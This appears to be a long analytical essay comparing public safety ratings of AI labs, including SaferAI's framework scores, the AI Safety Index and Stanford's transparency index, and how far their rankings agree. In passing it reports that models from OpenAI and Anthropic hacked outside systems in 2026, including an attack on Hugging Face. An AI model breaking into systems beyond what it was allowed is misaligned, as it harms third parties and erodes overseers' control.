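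Meta's rank above Google DeepMind is the most surprising result, because AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind about 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the ranking to the text of the frameworks. Meta describes concrete scenarios in which a model could cause a catastrophe, such as automating an attack on a well-defended company network, and gives more detail on monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The ratings differ because Stein-Perlman also gave credit for research and testing, where Google DeepMind is far ahead of Meta.

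Eight of the twelve labs scored 0% for looking for dangers that aren't already on their lists, and the other four scored 10%. No lab expresses the risk it will accept as a probability combined with a severity. The median score for measures against losing control of a model is 6%, and the labs mostly describe research they intend to do.

The bottom row of the table is the score of a hypothetical lab that copied the best published provision on each item. It would get 54%, three times the median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also give this figure as 51% in their discussion and conclusion, where they put this lab's score for analysis and evaluation at 28% instead of 39%. The 28% can't be right, because OpenAI alone has 28% in that part despite getting only 10% for its security thresholds, an item on which G42 got 90%. A lab that combined the two texts would score higher than OpenAI.

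Even 54% is an optimistic target, because a lab would have to combine passages from companies of very different sizes and businesses, and practices that suit one may not suit another. Companies outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider to be at the frontier got the best mark on 24 of the 65 items. These companies may have better ideas, but they may also find it easier to make ambitious promises, because their models are further from the point at which keeping those promises would be a burden.

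Another difficulty is that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. G42 came third overall and scored 90% for its management risk committee, a criterion on which no other lab scored above 25%. Stelling and colleagues disclose the connection, and the marks may well be fair, but a lab has an advantage when the people marking its framework also helped to draft it.

### How much the raters agreed

One researcher marked the first three parts, and another marked governance. Two more reviewed all the marks for sound reasoning and consistency between labs, and the team kept revising until few disagreements remained. The team published a quotation and an explanation for each of the 780 marks, so readers can dispute individual marks.

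This is more open than most scorecards, but it doesn't show how often two people would reach the same mark on their own. A reviewer who has seen a colleague's mark of 50% and the argument for it is more likely to accept that mark than to arrive at it independently. When two members of Wang's team scored the White House commitments separately, they agreed on about three quarters of the marks.

SaferAI's July 2025 scores allow a rough check of its consistency. Stelling and colleagues report that only xAI and Google DeepMind changed their frameworks during their study, so SaferAI apparently scored the same texts twice for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Its scores for parts of those texts changed considerably. For risk identification, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists Meta at 33% and OpenAI at 27%, while the later study lists them at 23% and 32%. In governance,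 Anthropic's score for naming someone responsible for each risk rose from 25% to 50%, while its score for incident procedures fell from 75% to 50%.

Most of these changes cancelled out, and the three labs' totals moved by no more than a point. The totals therefore seem steadier than the individual marks, at least when the same organisation does the marking. SaferAI's ranking is also more reliable where the gaps between labs are large. Anthropic and OpenAI are clearly ahead of Cohere, but the one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI could easily disappear in another round of marking.

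Two labs changed their frameworks, and because the list of items was fixed, Stelling and colleagues could identify the items on which each change lowered a lab's score. xAI's February 2025 draft committed it to having outside experts test its safeguards, and the August version dropped this. The draft also committed xAI to notifying law enforcement immediately in some cases, whereas the final version only has "we may notify". Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that review its decisions, and replaced their names with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

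The totals don't show all of this. xAI's total fell from 18% to 16%, but Google DeepMind's stayed at 20% because its mark for risk identification rose from 17% to 22% while its mark for governance fell from 16% to 12%. To tell whether a lab is weakening its promises, a reader has to look at the individual items.

### A rubric with seven broad items

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, proposed a simpler scheme with seven broad items, such as robustness, each graded from A to F. Unlike SaferAI, they didn't grade any labs, but suggested that others do so through expert surveys or audits. Some of their items concern whether a lab is likely to follow its framework, including whether the people carrying it out have clear roles and enough resources. An auditor with access to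 the lab could judge that much better than someone reading the text. Stelling and colleagues expect a framework that does well on their 65 items to do well on the rubric too. The rubric's weakness is that two graders can mean different things by "robust", and a lab with a C may not know what to change. SaferAI's narrower items make the needed changes clearer, but a lab could do well on individual items without having a plan that works as a whole.

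### What labs write and what they do

The main objection to rating published frameworks is that a lab may ignore a good one or manage its risks well despite a thin one. Stelling and colleagues accept this, and add that they mark whether a lab has committed to a process, not how good the process is. A lab could get a high mark for defining capability thresholds even if they are too high to catch a dangerous model before release, or for promising an outside audit even if the auditor it hires isn't really independent.

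xAI is their example of a lab that didn't follow through. Its framework committed it to sharing the results of its tests, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the usual document for such results. The thresholds in xAI's February draft would also have mattered for this model, because Grok 4's abilities in cyber tests exceeded them. The final framework, which came out in August, no longer had those thresholds. A rater who marked the August text without knowing this history would see only that xAI had no such thresholds, and not that it had dropped them just after a model passed them.

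Examples of labs that do more than they write are harder to find, because outsiders mostly can't see what labs do. In its first framework, OpenAI committed to a dedicated group for identifying new kinds of risk. The current framework has no equivalent commitment, and OpenAI may have disbanded the group or kept it without writing it down. Stelling and colleagues reply that they chose practices labs ought to document publicly, so a lab that doesn't document them deserves a low mark as a matter of accountability, even if its staff are careful. That is a reasonable defence, but it means the mark doesn't measure how safely the lab works.

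The gap is widest on the items closest to safety culture. One SaferAI item rates whether staff can speak up. Anthropic got 90% on it for promising anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and no non-disparagement agreements that would discourage people from raising safety concerns. xAI got 75% for promising to protect whistleblowers, including those who go to the government about an imminent threat. OpenAI got 25% because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy but doesn't include a commitment not to retaliate. None of these marks depends on whether anyone has used the channels or what happened to them afterwards. NVIDIA got the highest mark for risk culture, 75%, largely for writing that it builds awareness of risk into its engineers' daily work.

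A newer reply is that governments have started to make the frameworks binding, as California did with SB 53. The EU AI Act's code of practice requires signatories to give the AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. Labs that can be punished for departing from their frameworks have a reason to follow them, which makes the texts better evidence of what the labs do.

A regulator can hold a lab to a firm promise such as "we will halt development", but can do little about "we may consider halting". SaferAI gives less credit for the weaker wording, so its ratings partly reflect how much of a framework a regulator could enforce. Most of the frameworks use weaker wording for their most important decisions, such as pausing development, so the law adds little there. The courts also haven't settled what counts as a violation.

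Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a separate document for legal compliance, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025. Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's main framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, because it was more comprehensive. If only the compliance document is binding, Anthropic's 34% score is for a document it could depart from without breaking SB 53.

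## How the small trackers compare with the larger indexes

SaferAI rates each lab's safety framework on 65 items. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has four items on the framework and 33 on other matters, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, user privacy, military work and protection for whistleblowers. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's researchers present this difference as a choice of depth over breadth. Anyone using a rating as an outside standard would hope that broad and narrow ratings rank the labs in roughly the same order.

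### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the first edition of its index in late 2024, covering six labs. (Its website gives the date as November, but its 2025 report gives December.) It added one lab in each later edition, in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. Those three editions had 33, 35 and 37 items.

For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff sorted the evidence into a grading sheet for each domain and sent the sheets to seven reviewers. Most are professors, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, the advocacy group whose lawyer disagreed with OpenAI about the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest.

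Reviewers graded only the domains in their own field. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains, so a domain counts for a sixth of the total whether it has four items or ten. These are the Future of Life Institute's grades for July 2026, with the number of items in each domain in brackets:

| Lab | Risk assessment (6) | Current harms (9) | Safety frameworks (4) | Existential safety (4) | Governance and accountability (4) | Information sharing (10) | Overall |
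|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F (0.47) |
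| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F (0.33) |

The numerical scores are safer to use than the letter grades. OpenAI got a C+ in December 2025 and a C in July 2026, and the institute marked this as a decline. But OpenAI's score only fell from 2.31 to 2.28, crossing the cutoff at 2.3. The July report also lists OpenAI's grade as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

The reviewers grade each lab on an absolute scale, without comparing it to the others. On the July 2025 grading sheet for safety frameworks, a C meant that a framework would prevent catastrophic risks "with a moderate degree of confidence", and a B meant a high degree. Anthropic got a C that July, a C+ in December and a B- in July 2026. In the 2026 edition, the reviewers criticised Anthropic for retreating from its promise to pause but credited its new framework with detailed definitions, thresholds and outside reviews. Those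 additions seem to have affected the grade more than the retreat did.

Governance and accountability is the domain closest to safety culture. Three of its four items concern whistleblowing, and one of those covers whether staff feel they can safely report a concern, judged by leaders' behaviour, past incidents and outside evidence. In July 2026 the reviewers found that the record didn't match the policy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or Alibaba. They cited complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind, for example. The institute still warns that its focus on observable practices may undervalue safety culture.

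### Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that other companies build products on. Researchers at Stanford and several other universities score the companies that make these models on how much they disclose. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), uses 100 items that follow a model from its making to its use. Thirty-four concern what went into the model, such as the main sources of its training data, the instructions given to data workers, and the computing power and energy used in training. The rest concern the model itself, including its tests, and what happens after its release. The index measures disclosure, so a company with a dangerous model could score well by being open about it.

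The team asked 23 companies for reports on their own practices and scored 13. It gathered the information itself for six companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so the score partly measures how much effort a company put into the index. Anthropic still scored higher than OpenAI, which wrote its own report. OpenAI satisfied only two items that Anthropic didn't, one on rewards for people who find flaws and one on how long it keeps users' data.

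IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest score in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average was about 41. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a low rank but gain little from a high one.

IBM is also one of the Seoul signatories that had still not published a framework for severe risks in December 2025. It would look exemplary to someone who read only the transparency index, and like a company that broke its word to someone who read only METR's list. Both impressions would be right, because the two raters assessed different things.

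Large labs also look much better in the study of the White House commitments, where members of the Frontier Model Forum far outscored the other companies. Both teams relied mainly on company disclosures, but the White House items came from promises that the leading labs had been the first to sign, while many of the Stanford items cover information those labs prefer to keep secret, particularly about training data and computing power.

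The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024 and then fell to about 41 in December 2025. These averages aren't directly comparable. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies for reports, and many disclosed things for the first time. In 2025 they changed the items and added companies that disclose little. But some of the fall reflects companies disclosing less than before. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, and in 2025 it didn't. Of the companies that the team scored in both years, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Anthropic lost only 5.

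### All the ratings side by side

The table below includes every rating so far that compares several labs. It leaves out the OpenAI Report Card and The Midas Project's legal complaints because they concern only one lab.

| Rating and operator | Labs | Items | Scale | Who scores | Evidence | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the first safety policies, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues | 6 | 42 | Percentage and letter | 15 researchers | Policies written for the British government | October 2023, once |
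| AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman | 7 | Weighted items in 7 categories | Percentage | One person | Anything public | April 2024; rebuilt May 2025; last update September 2025 |
| Seoul Commitment Tracker, The Midas Project | 16 | Each part of the Seoul commitments | Met or not, and a letter | The Midas Project | Company policies and known conduct | February 2025; no later results |
| List and comparison of frameworks, METR | 20 signatories, 12 with frameworks | 9 | Present or absent | METR's staff | Published frameworks | February 2025; comparison December 2025 |
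| Framework ratings, SaferAI | 12 | 65 | Percentage | Two researchers, with two more checking | Published frameworks | October 2024; updated July 2026 |
| Study of the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues | 16 | 30 | Percentage | Two researchers, then four together | Companies' own documents | 2025, once |
| AI Safety Index, Future of Life Institute | 9 | 37 | F to A+ (0 to 4.3) | Seven outside experts | Anything public, and a questionnaire | Late 2024; fourth edition July 2026 |
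| Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues | 13 | 100 | 0 to 100 | The research team | Companies' reports and other disclosures | October 2023; third edition December 2025 |

The indexes have more people behind them than the trackers do. The institute brings in seven outside reviewers, and the Stanford team spent a year on its third edition, much of it corresponding with companies. But SaferAI has more items than the institute, and The Midas Project covered more companies than either index.

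**Criteria.** The institute chose items for its 2025 report partly because they show real differences between labs. This helps to rank labs, but it makes the report less likely to include a practice that every lab neglects, so a lab's grade isn't a fraction of everything it ought to be doing. The institute also preferred items that reward what labs have done over what they have said, whereas SaferAI rated only commitments. In July 2025, xAI had a draft framework, which SaferAI gave 18%, but had published almost nothing about testing its models, for which the institute's reviewers gave it 0 out of 4.

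Some of the institute's items reflect its own aims. For example, it checks whether a lab has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and whether the lab answered the institute's questionnaire.

The institute sets a cut-off date for evidence and keeps old editions on its website, so readers can tell which evidence came too late to affect a grade. The cut-off for the July 2026 edition was 3 June, so OpenAI's C in that edition doesn't reflect its models' attack on Hugging Face in July.

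SaferAI revises its scores continuously. The Future of Life Institute's grading sheets for July 2025 include a copy of the scores from 24 June, with Anthropic at 36%, OpenAI at 34%, Meta at 26%, Google DeepMind at 22% and xAI at 19%. By 17 July, when the press reported the scores, all five had fallen by one to four points. Meta fell the furthest, to 22%, so comparing only that score with its final score of 21% understates how much its total changed. Outsiders might not have noticed these changes without the institute's copy.

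Continuous revision can keep a rating current only while someone keeps doing it, and both AI Lab Watch and the Seoul tracker have gone out of date. For the index, the institute's staff still use AI Lab Watch's list of technical safety research as evidence on existential safety, and they add newer papers themselves.

Regular editions aren't fully comparable either. Between July and December 2025 the institute dropped two tests of how well models resist attacks and added four items, two of them about signing the EU's code of practice and the Seoul commitments. Before the July 2026 edition, two reviewers left the panel and one joined. The Stanford index is supposed to be annual, but 19 months passed between its second and third editions.

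The institute chose labs for its 2026 edition mostly by their models' rank on Arena, a public leaderboard, on 11 April. It also wanted at least one lab each from North America, Europe and Asia, and it kept DeepSeek for one more edition although its models had dropped out of the top ten. Seven of the nine labs had signed the Seoul commitments. SaferAI rates Microsoft and Amazon, which aren't in the index. SaferAI leaves out labs that have no framework, while the institute gives them an F or a D- for that domain. The Seoul tracker was the only graded rating to cover all the original signatories, including Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute.

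Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear in AI Lab Watch, the Seoul tracker, SaferAI's ratings and both indexes. Any test of whether these ratings agree can therefore compare only five labs.

### Do they put the labs in the same order?

SaferAI's second round and the institute's second edition came out on the same day, 17 July 2025, and the AI Lab Watch scores are from four days earlier. The raters were judging the five labs at nearly the same moment, so later events can't explain much of the difference between them. The table gives each lab's rank among the five, with its score:

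| Lab | SaferAI | AI Safety Index | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 (35%) | 1 (2.64) | 1 (27%) |
| OpenAI | 2 (33%) | 2 (2.10) | 3 (17%) |
| Google DeepMind | 4 (20%) | 3 (1.76) | 2 (21%) |
| Meta | 3 (22%) | 5 (1.06) | 4 (5%) |
| xAI | 5 (18%) | 4 (1.23) | 5 (3%) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orders are. It is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and -1 if one is the reverse of the other. With $d$ for the difference between a lab's two ranks and $n$ for the number of labs, the formula is

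$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

SaferAI and the institute agree on Anthropic and OpenAI. They differ by one place on Google DeepMind, two on Meta and one on xAI, so the squared differences add up to 6:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{5 \times 24} = 0.70$$

This apparent agreement is weak evidence because it covers only five labs. Of the 120 ways to order five labs, 14 match SaferAI's order at least this well, so a random order would reach 0.70 or better about 12% of the time.

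AI Lab Watch's ranking has a correlation of 0.80 with the index's and 0.70 with SaferAI's. A random ranking would match or beat the 0.80 about 7% of the time. The agreement among all three rankings is more convincing than the agreement between any two, since three random rankings would agree this closely less than one time in 20. But that calculation assumes that the raters worked independently, which is not entirely true.

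Nearly all the agreement between SaferAI and the index comes from the top two labs. Without Anthropic and OpenAI, SaferAI ranks the remaining labs Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI, while the institute ranks them Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta. The correlation for those three labs is -0.5. Three labs are far too few for that number to mean much by itself, but it shows that the 0.70 correlation is poor evidence of agreement about the labs below the top two.

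Later editions have the same pattern. These are the orders of the five labs in each rating since July 2025, leaving out the other companies:

| Rating | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
| SaferAI, July 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google DeepMind | xAI |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI | Meta |
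| Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI | Meta |
| Wan and colleagues, December 2025 | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |

The Stanford row relies on Wan and colleagues listing their middle group from highest to lowest, which they appear to do. SaferAI's full study of twelve frameworks had the same order as its July 2025 ratings.

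Anthropic is first in every row, but it hasn't led every rating. OpenAI beat it by one item in the White House study, and both Meta and OpenAI were ahead of it in the first transparency index, in 2023. OpenAI is second in the three editions of the AI Safety Index since July 2025 and in SaferAI's ratings over the same period. But Google DeepMind is ahead of OpenAI on AI Lab Watch and the latest transparency index, and was also ahead in SaferAI's first round in 2024.

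Meta and xAI have changed places more than once. Axios reported that Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the July 2026 index and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The two had been close in December 2025, when xAI scored 1.17 and Meta 1.10. The Future of Life Institute scored the five labs in fourth to eighth place within 0.19 points of each other, so a slightly different panel could easily have put them in another order.

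The gap of 0.67 points in July 2026 is harder to dismiss. xAI lost 0.52 points and Meta gained 0.22. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and they criticised the company over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of real people, including minors. The second complaint can't have lowered xAI's grade for current harms, which was already an F in December. xAI had also answered the questionnaire for the December edition but not for July 2026, and Meta had done the opposite. Answering is one of the ten items on information sharing, where xAI went from a C to a D and Meta from a D- to a D+. Because reviewers choose their own weights, nobody outside the panel can say how much of the change is due to the questionnaire.

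### How much of the agreement is borrowed

The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index came close to copying SaferAI's scores, which would have made the two agree partly because they contained the same numbers. The institute wrote that its safety frameworks domain "imports SaferAI's in-depth assessment". Its grading sheet gave reviewers SaferAI's mark for every item, with the weights and totals, and a blank row for their own grades.

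The reviewers did not copy SaferAI's totals. They gave Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI the same 1.5 out of 4, though SaferAI had scored them 26%, 22% and 19% respectively. They ranked Anthropic (2.15) above OpenAI (2.0), as SaferAI did.

The effect on the overall ranking is easy to check, because the institute published the scores for each domain that year. Without the safety frameworks domain, the averages would be as follows:

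| Lab | All six domains | Without safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.74 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.11 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 1.81 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.18 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 0.97 |

The order is the same, so the correlation with SaferAI is still 0.70. The order also stays the same if the existential safety domain, where the institute uses AI Lab Watch's list of research, is removed too. Copied scores therefore don't explain the agreement in July 2025.

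By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute had changed the arrangement so that its reviewers did all the scoring, though they still used SaferAI's items and evidence. The scores no longer include SaferAI's opinions of the labs, but they still reflect its opinion of what matters in a framework. For example, one of SaferAI's items is whether a lab has an executive risk officer, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that only Anthropic described such a post in detail. That month the institute's reviewers praised Anthropic for having a Responsible Scaling Officer, and the institute advised Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer. Because the reviewers used SaferAI's items and evidence, this agreement should not be counted as two raters reaching the same conclusion independently.

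The institute also names SaferAI and AI Lab Watch as inspirations, and all three rely on the same few dozen company documents. It's impossible to measure how much this raises the correlation. A rater with different sources, such as an auditor with access to the labs, might agree much less with all three.

### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors have had a similar problem for much longer, because the agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct often disagree about the same company. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six of the main agencies, including MSCI, S&P Global and Sustainalytics. It sorted all the items the agencies score into one list of categories and worked out how much of the disagreement came from each of three sources.

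Berg's (2022) slides, *ESG Measurement and Impact*, describe three sources of disagreement between ESG rating agencies. Scope is which attributes a rater includes, measurement is how it measures them, and weight is how it combines them into a score. Berg and colleagues found that measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. The agencies mostly disagreed about how well a company was doing on the same attribute.

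Nobody has done this calculation for ratings of AI labs. It would need every rater's item-level scores for more than five labs, sorted into one list. But the July 2025 figures are detailed enough to show the effects of all three sources.

Most of the disagreement over Meta and xAI comes from differences in scope. SaferAI looks only at frameworks, where Meta was stronger. On the index, Meta was also a point ahead in risk assessment, but xAI made up the gap in governance (1.85 against 0.85) and information sharing (2.3 against 1.0), which have little to do with frameworks. The index's panel gave a lot of weight to lobbying that year. It credited xAI's chief executive for supporting SB 1047, an earlier Californian AI safety bill, and marked Meta down for lobbying against AI safety laws. It also credited xAI for answering the questionnaire and publishing the instructions that steer its model.

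Google DeepMind's ranking also depends on what an index covers. Its lead over OpenAI on AI Lab Watch comes mostly from safety research, which carries 14% of the weight. Only two of the institute's 33 items cover research. The institute also counts governance, which Stein-Perlman had dropped and where OpenAI has the stronger record.

Raters differ in measurement when they assess the same attribute and reach different results, as they did on whistleblowing. In June 2025, SaferAI gave OpenAI 1% for a culture in which staff speak up, and xAI 75%. In a report that reprints those scores, the institute's reviewers praised OpenAI as the only lab to have published its whistleblowing policy and called on xAI to do the same. SaferAI had read only the labs' frameworks, while the institute's staff had read the policy itself. Neither rater had asked the employees. Whistleblowing is one of the few items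 that bear directly on safety culture, so the choice between the two ratings would matter more here than a correlation of 0.70 suggests.

Raters can also disagree when they have the same evidence. The panel saw that SaferAI had scored Meta and xAI seven points apart, but the panelists' grades for the two companies averaged to a tie. The institute attributes such differences to how each reviewer weights the items, but a letter scale with wide steps would hide a gap of that size anyway.

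Category weights matter less, and changing them in AI Lab Watch barely altered its ranking. But they can still matter when two labs have close scores. If the institute had given risk assessment about 29% of the total weight in July 2025, instead of a sixth, Meta would have tied with xAI. Stein-Perlman gives his own risk assessment category 27%.

Berg and colleagues also found a rater effect, in which an agency's overall view of a company influences its scores in particular categories. The institute's reviewers could be doing the same, since their grading sheets name the labs. In December 2025 Anthropic had the best score in all six domains, which might be because it was the best in each or because the reviewers expected it to be. The grades vary a lot within some labs, which counts against a strong effect. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI got a B for current harms and an F for existential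 safety. Publishing the individual reviewers' grades, even without names, would help show whether there is a rater effect, but the institute keeps them confidential.

More ratings won't necessarily make the raters agree more. Berg (2025) looks back on the ESG study in *Aggregate Confusion* and points out that ESG ratings, unlike credit ratings, have no single measurable outcome. If an agency rates a company's credit highly and the company then defaults, everyone can see the mistake. Raters of AI labs have no equivalent of a default, because the catastrophes they worry about haven't happened.

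Forcing all raters to use one method would make their ratings agree without making them more accurate. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose this for ESG ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure and make it easier for companies to manipulate. They think ratings that disagree still contain useful information, and their main evidence is the relationship between ESG scores and stock returns. Showing the same for ratings of AI labs will require comparing them with something other than stock returns.

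## What public evidence can show about a lab

DeepSeek scored 0% for risk assessment on AI Lab Watch in July 2025. Stein-Perlman had found no public evidence worth a point on whether DeepSeek tested its models for dangerous capabilities, but DeepSeek could still have run such tests. Most low marks leave the same doubt, because raters see only what labs publish, what journalists uncover and, for the Future of Life Institute, what labs write in a questionnaire.

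### Four meanings of a low score

A low mark on an item can mean that a practice is:

- Absent: the lab doesn't do it.
- Undisclosed: the lab does it but hasn't told the public.
- Missed: the lab has published it, but the rater didn't find it or didn't recognise it.
- Poor: the rater found it and thought the lab did it badly.

Absent and poor practices are matters of safety. An undisclosed practice is a matter of communication, and a missed one is the rater's mistake.

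Common sense can sometimes show whether a lab scored zero because it lacks something or because it hasn't disclosed it. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the website for the index by Wan and colleagues, lists zeros for Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI on basic facts about a model, such as its size and components. OpenAI certainly knows how large its models are, so its zero means that it chooses not to disclose this. A zero for protecting whistleblowers is harder to interpret, since a lab might have no protections.

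The Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, checked how well companies had kept an accord on AI and elections. Anthropic's reply to Senator Mark Warner covered seven of the eight commitments and left out the one on educating the public, which the center marked "Commitment Not Met". Anthropic may have done nothing to educate the public, or it may have done something and not mentioned it. The center labelled its partial ratings "per self-report", so readers know that the evidence came from the company.

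Raters can also miss what a lab has published. The World Benchmarking Alliance relied on public information in English when it scored 2,000 large companies on their social conduct. A rater who did the same with AI labs could miss anything DeepSeek or Zhipu published only in Chinese. To catch such mistakes, the Alliance sends each company a draft assessment. A company that doesn't respond can't appeal and has to wait for the next round to add information.

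A rater who reads all the public evidence may still not recognise a practice that takes an unfamiliar form. Bug's *Ocjene sigurnosti umjetne inteligencije vodećih tvrtki*, a Croatian summary of the AI Safety Index, reports that the institute behind the index cautioned that stricter national rules in China may explain why Chinese labs did worse on self-governance and transparency. A lab that must follow a regulator's rules has less reason to publish its own policy.

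SaferAI's scale separates poor practices from missing information, because a lab gets 0% on a subject only if its framework doesn't mention it. But this distinction is lost in the average. A lab with 50% on half of the items and 0% on the rest averages 25%, the same as a lab with 25% on every item. The first lab may have private practices that would raise its score if published, while the second has published something on every subject.

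### Two labs that do the same things

Suppose a scorecard has 20 yes-or-no items of equal weight, and Lab A and Lab B each do 14 of them. Lab A has published 12 of its 14 practices and Lab B has published five. If the rater finds everything the labs have published and gives no credit for unpublished practices, Lab A gets 60% and Lab B gets 25%.

In general,

$$\text{score} = p \times d \times f$$

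where $p$ is the share of items that the lab does, $d$ is the share of those that it has published, and $f$ is the share of the published ones that the rater finds. For Lab B,

$$\frac{14}{20} \times \frac{5}{14} \times 1 = 25\%$$

If the rater overlooks one of Lab B's five documents, the score falls to 20%. If Lab B instead publishes seven more of its existing practices, the score rises to 60%, although its engineers do nothing differently.

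The rule can also rank labs in the wrong order. Lab C does only ten of the 20 things but publishes all ten, so it scores 50%, twice Lab B's score, even though Lab B does four more. If a staff survey found Labs A and B equally careful, the scorecard would wrongly suggest that the survey had failed.

Leaving out items on which a lab is silent would be worse. Labs seldom announce what they don't do, so all three would score 100% on the remaining items, and a lab could get a perfect score by publishing one good practice.

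A range would be more accurate. Lab A would get between 60% and 100%, Lab B between 25% and 100%, and Lab C between 50% and 100%. All three ranges overlap from 60% to 100%, as they should, because public evidence can't show which of these labs does most. But a table of these ranges wouldn't rank the labs, and newspapers would probably ignore it.

### Should silence count as zero?

The argument for a zero is that the public can rely only on what it can check. If Lab B keeps a good plan private, outsiders can't judge it or notice when the lab drops it. The public also can't count on labs to reveal their problems. After models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside systems in 2026, Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins, wrote in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) that the public knew about these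 failures only because the companies had chosen to disclose them.

Scoring silence as zero also gives labs a reason to publish. Economists have an argument, called unravelling, that this pressure can make silence informative. The lab with the most to show publishes first. Readers then think less of every silent lab, so the next-best lab publishes too, and this continues until only the labs with nothing to show are silent. If that happened, a zero for silence would also be accurate.

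Unravelling requires that disclosure carry little risk or burden and that labs care about their marks, and neither is reliably true. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire in 2026, although answering would have earned them credit. Disclosure also carries legal risks. According to Inc. Russia, Lily Li, a lawyer who specialises in privacy and AI, thinks a company that makes a very specific public promise and then breaks it could be sued for deceptive advertising. A lab's lawyers may therefore advise it not to describe a good practice publicly.

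The argument against scoring undisclosed information as zero is that the score then measures how well a lab communicates, which favours companies with the staff to write everything up. It also penalises silence that may be legitimate. The Seoul commitments let companies withhold some sensitive information, so a tracker that counted every silence as a broken promise would mark companies down for using an exception in the text they signed.

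The rule also works badly for failures. A lab gains marks for publishing a good practice but may lose them for admitting that its model broke into another company's systems. If it hid the incident, it would lose nothing. Raters can reduce this problem by giving credit for reporting incidents, as Stein-Perlman did, but the credit would have to outweigh the marks lost for the incident itself.

In August 2026 Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safety practices for frontier AI, graded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI from public evidence. Two of its staff scored the companies separately, a third helped settle differences, and the companies could reply. Some of the companies said that the grades missed undisclosed measures, and Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026) points out that a company can have internal measures without documenting them in public.

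Both sides have a point, because they want the score to measure different things. A zero is fair if the score measures how accountable a lab has made itself to outsiders, as Stelling and colleagues say theirs does, but misleading if readers take it to measure how carefully the lab works.

The AI Safety Index mixes disclosure with conduct, so readers can't tell from the grade how much of a lab's lead comes from doing more and how much from being more transparent. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed "relatively strong transparency" first among the reasons for Anthropic's lead. Sabina Nong, who works on the index, made a similar point in Scripps News' *AI safety report warns industry is 'structurally unprepared' for rising risks* (2025), describing the top companies as "doing more in a publicly transparent way". The Stanford index avoids this problem by measuring only disclosure.

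Raters could lessen the dispute by asking for less detail. A lab can say that it has an emergency plan, who approved it and when staff last rehearsed it, without publishing the steps. Few labs would have a good excuse for withholding that information, so a zero would be reasonable if they did. For security details that could help a thief, a score of "not shown" would be fairer than a zero.

### What an auditor with access could settle

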